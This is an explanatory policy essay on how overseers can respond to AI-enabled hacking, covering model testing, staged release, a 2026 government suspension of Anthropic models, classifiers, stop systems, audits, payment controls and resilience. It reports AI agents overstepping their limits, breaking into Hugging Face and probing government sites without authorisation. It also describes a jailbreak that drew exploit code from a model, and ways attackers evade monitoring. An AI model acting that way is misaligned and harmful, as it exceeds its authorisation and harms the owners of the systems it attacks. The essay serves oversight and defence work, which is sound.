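An AI agent can break into a network in under three hours without using anything that a supplier could have refused to sell. Overseers can still act on four things: the model the attacker uses, the company that built it, the payments and identities that criminals rely on, and the systems under attack. How well each option works depends on whether overseers can act within the response window and which attackers they would miss.

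### Testing a model and releasing it in stages

Before a release, testers usually reduce a model's safeguards to see what it can do, by setting it tasks such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected program. Then they restore the safeguards and try to get past them. In September 2026, OpenAI used such tests to place its Astra model in its "Critical" category for hacking, the first model in that category. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, the company held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that this version had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

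These tests happen early enough, but they can miss what people do with a model afterwards. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe how users can make a released model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, connecting it to tools and other models, or giving it data the testers never had, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown flaw. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest that testers ask what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit.

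An article in Just Security compares this with testing medicines. A drug has a fixed formula, but a model behaves differently depending on its users, any further training and the systems it connects to.

A developer that expects its tests to miss something can release a model in stages, starting with people who will use it for defence. Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that do defensive security work, while Fable has strong safeguards and went to the public.

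Early access to a model helps defenders more when they can install fixes quickly. Suppose a software maker gets a model 30 days before the public does and takes 20 days to find a flaw and write a fix. Its customers then have ten days to install the fix before the model is public. A cloud company may need one day, but a hospital that updates its scanners every three months will probably still be exposed. The fix can also help attackers, who can study it to learn where the flaw was.

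### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government's most forceful action against a released model came three days after Anthropic launched these two.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order invites developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
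| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

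The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile actors could do the same (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic is right, the order removed an ability that anyone could still get by downloading Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave Congress little information to counter its account. He said the decision rested on the government's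 own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

The complaints about process are easier to assess. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The department often sends private letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it had never used one to shut out every foreign national.

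The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its earlier advice on remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Kessler confirmed that there had been no cross-department review and said the law didn't require one. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

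The order was fast, since a government can within hours switch off a model that runs on one company's servers. But it also took Mythos away from the people using it for defence, and the first of them waited two weeks to get it back. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could discover the technique. Anthropic says the June case would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would help officials decide when to act, though it would be better if companies were not the only ones writing it.

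### Duties while a model runs

Most legal thresholds for AI count only the computing power used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 measures that could apply during inference instead. They include monitoring what users ask for, verifying which model is answering, and blocking dangerous requests. Large providers already use the basic technology for 15 of the 20, so governments could require many of them without waiting for new research.

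In Fable, for example, smaller AI systems called classifiers read each conversation and can block the model's reply. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some ordinary searches for software flaws, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter should still be some distance from anything dangerous. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that staff can investigate patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

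A classifier acts before the user gets an answer, which is fast enough even for a three-hour break-in. A review of stored conversations is usually too slow to prevent the first attack, but it can lead to a ban before the next. Attackers can split a job across many accounts so that each request looks innocent. These checks also intrude on privacy far more than checks on a training run, because they involve reading what people write.

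Ansari finds that none of the 20 measures is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because the state could lie about what the model is doing. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the measures and agreed exactly on five.

### What happens inside the company

Rules that apply at release come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as when an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed more cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months. OpenAI now runs frontier training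 without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. If the system fails, model output stops too, so a fault can't leave models running with no way to stop them.

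Those thirty-five seconds cover only the last part of a response and are about 0.3% of a three-hour break-in, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The system also can't stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers. Better monitoring would shorten the wait for a decision, but it takes a lot of computing power, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. Outside testers have also found gaps in internal monitoring.

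In November OpenAI began a pilot in which people from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. Assessors inside the company can see problems that testing the finished model would miss, but they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

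The White House has asked for something similar from six companies. On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to do three things by the end of the month:

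- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan for technical controls, including controls that keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways

The companies also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

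The six AI companies' commitment to hire auditors is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell AI models, did not sign the commitment, and neither did any Chinese developer.

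Auditors who visit a few times a year won't catch an agent in the middle of a break-in. But they can check in advance that the company's fast controls work, for example by staging a false alarm and timing how long staff take to stop the model. Such drills would test the accord better than counting the auditors hired.

### Payments and identity

Criminals who want money need a way to receive it. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) studied the businesses behind spam emails for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers followed nearly a billion links from spam to the shops behind them, then placed more than 100 test orders to find out which banks took the payments. Three banks handled payments for about 95% of the goods.

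A spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank that will accept card payments for counterfeit drugs takes much longer. The bank account is therefore a chokepoint, although it is neither a material input nor a model. Few banks provide the service, investigators can identify them by buying from the sellers, and the banks can close the sellers' accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) found that banks closed accounts when brand owners complained through the card networks, and that some sellers struggled to replace them.

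This works against a business that has to take thousands of payments over several months. To stop a single large fraud, a bank has to act before the money moves on. Since 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. A hold like that would have given Arup's employee in Hong Kong time to telephone the real finance chief. Holds also delay honest customers, so banks can't use them on every transfer.

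Criminals can avoid banks by demanding cryptocurrency, although they don't always keep it. In 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers 75 bitcoins, and about a month later the FBI recovered 63.7 of them. Payment controls miss spies, saboteurs and political propagandists, because these attackers don't need the victim's money.

AI companies could also check who their customers are. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 pretended to be a security firm, and a check might have exposed them. Ansari notes that such checks are harder for inference than for training. A company that trains a large model is a big customer with a job lasting months, whereas requests to a finished model arrive in enormous numbers, often from other programs.

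Cost also limits identity checks. An AI-assisted check on a DNA customer costs about $1.18, and at that price, checking a billion chatbot users would cost more than a billion dollars. It makes more sense to check only people who want the riskiest functions, such as unrestricted help with hacking. Some attackers would still get through using false documents and front companies, as they did with chips, but each ban would then force the attacker to find a new identity instead of just a new email address.

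### Strengthening what attackers aim at

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the effort into defences where people use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. Someone who asks for a polite email about an unpaid invoice may be an accountant or a fraudster, and the email could be identical in both cases. The email service that delivers the message has more information, including the sender's history, the link in the message and how many other people received it.

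They also expect controls on who can have powerful models to weaken, which would leave a society that relied on those controls badly exposed. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit damage and speed up recovery. Most of these defences, such as backups, better login checks and security updates, also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context is convincing for fraud and persuasion, but weaker for a request to find and exploit flaws in a named hospital's network without permission, which a classifier can often recognise. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That gives society time to adapt to AI's ordinary uses. But attackers don't have procurement rules or safety reviews, and hackers were using Artex within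 weeks of its release. Slow adoption makes hospitals less safe if their attackers adopt AI quickly.

AI can speed up defence too. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that other programs use. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries before the proofs would work.

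People have rarely done this because it took so long. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, or roughly two lines per working day. Comparing Claude's pace with that one overstates Claude's advantage, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires, while many of the new proofs cover much less. For example, one shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, memory errors are among the flaws hackers exploit most, and one repaired library can protect every program that uses it.

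A software fix protects a device only after somebody installs it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, not all of which had installed the fix. NotPetya exploited the same flaw six weeks after that. Some medical scanners and industrial controllers are so old that their makers no longer issue fixes, and their owners have to isolate them from the network or replace them.

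OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period when AI may help defenders more than attackers. It recommends that governments require AI companies and their customers to secure the systems they control, and lists underfunded maintenance among the old problems to fix. OpenAI stands to gain because it sells the tools that defenders would use, but the paper is right about maintenance, because AI has so far helped much more with writing fixes than with installing them.

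Resilience doesn't depend on identifying the attacker or the model, and a defence already in place isn't delayed by the need for permission. But resilience can't recover a stolen secret, so Goemans and colleagues treat it as a complement to controls on models and companies.

### Would this give a few people too much power?

Oversight is convenient when it covers only a handful of companies, but the small number also makes it dangerous, because whoever controls the overseer can put pressure on all of them at once. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that if a company needs official approval before it can earn money from a model, an administration can demand concessions in return. The administration might first ask for security tests and later ask the company to change the model's answers about politics.

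The 2026 rules already leave room for this. The executive order describes sharing new models as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for new models without publishing it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June, so the criticism is not only partisan.

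Leaving the decisions to companies also concentrates power. Anthropic chose which organisations would get Mythos first, and a bank on the list can find flaws in its own systems sooner than a competitor that isn't. It is better to limit what each decision-maker can do alone. For example, a law could let officials suspend a model at once but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a court or an independent panel reviewed the evidence and extended the order. In June, such a law would have allowed the same rapid shutdown but required the government to justify it to somebody outside the department. Secret evidence would make the panel's work difficult, but courts already handle it in other national security cases.

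Defences in thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies concentrate power much less, because no official can switch them all off or use them to control what people say. But nobody can make them all improve as fast as a single company can.

### Models that anyone can download

Neither the June order nor a company's halt system can reach an open-weight model after its release, because nobody can recall the copies. A government can require tests before a developer publishes the weights, but only from developers in its jurisdiction, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

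Closed models' lead over open-weight models gives only limited protection, because a weaker model can partly catch up by working longer. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while it worked.

Some controls still apply because the model has to run somewhere. A one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 13 H100 chips, so most people who want to run it at full size have to rent hardware. Two eight-chip servers would cost around $40 an hour, at $2.50 per chip per hour. The rental company can identify the customer and close the account, although it can't easily see what the model is doing. Compressed and smaller models can run on hardware that people own, so no provider can refuse them.

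For those models, overseers have to rely mostly on payment controls and resilience, which work the same way whatever model the attacker used. Tests of closed models also help, because they can show defenders that an adaptation buffer has started, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did for hacking in September.
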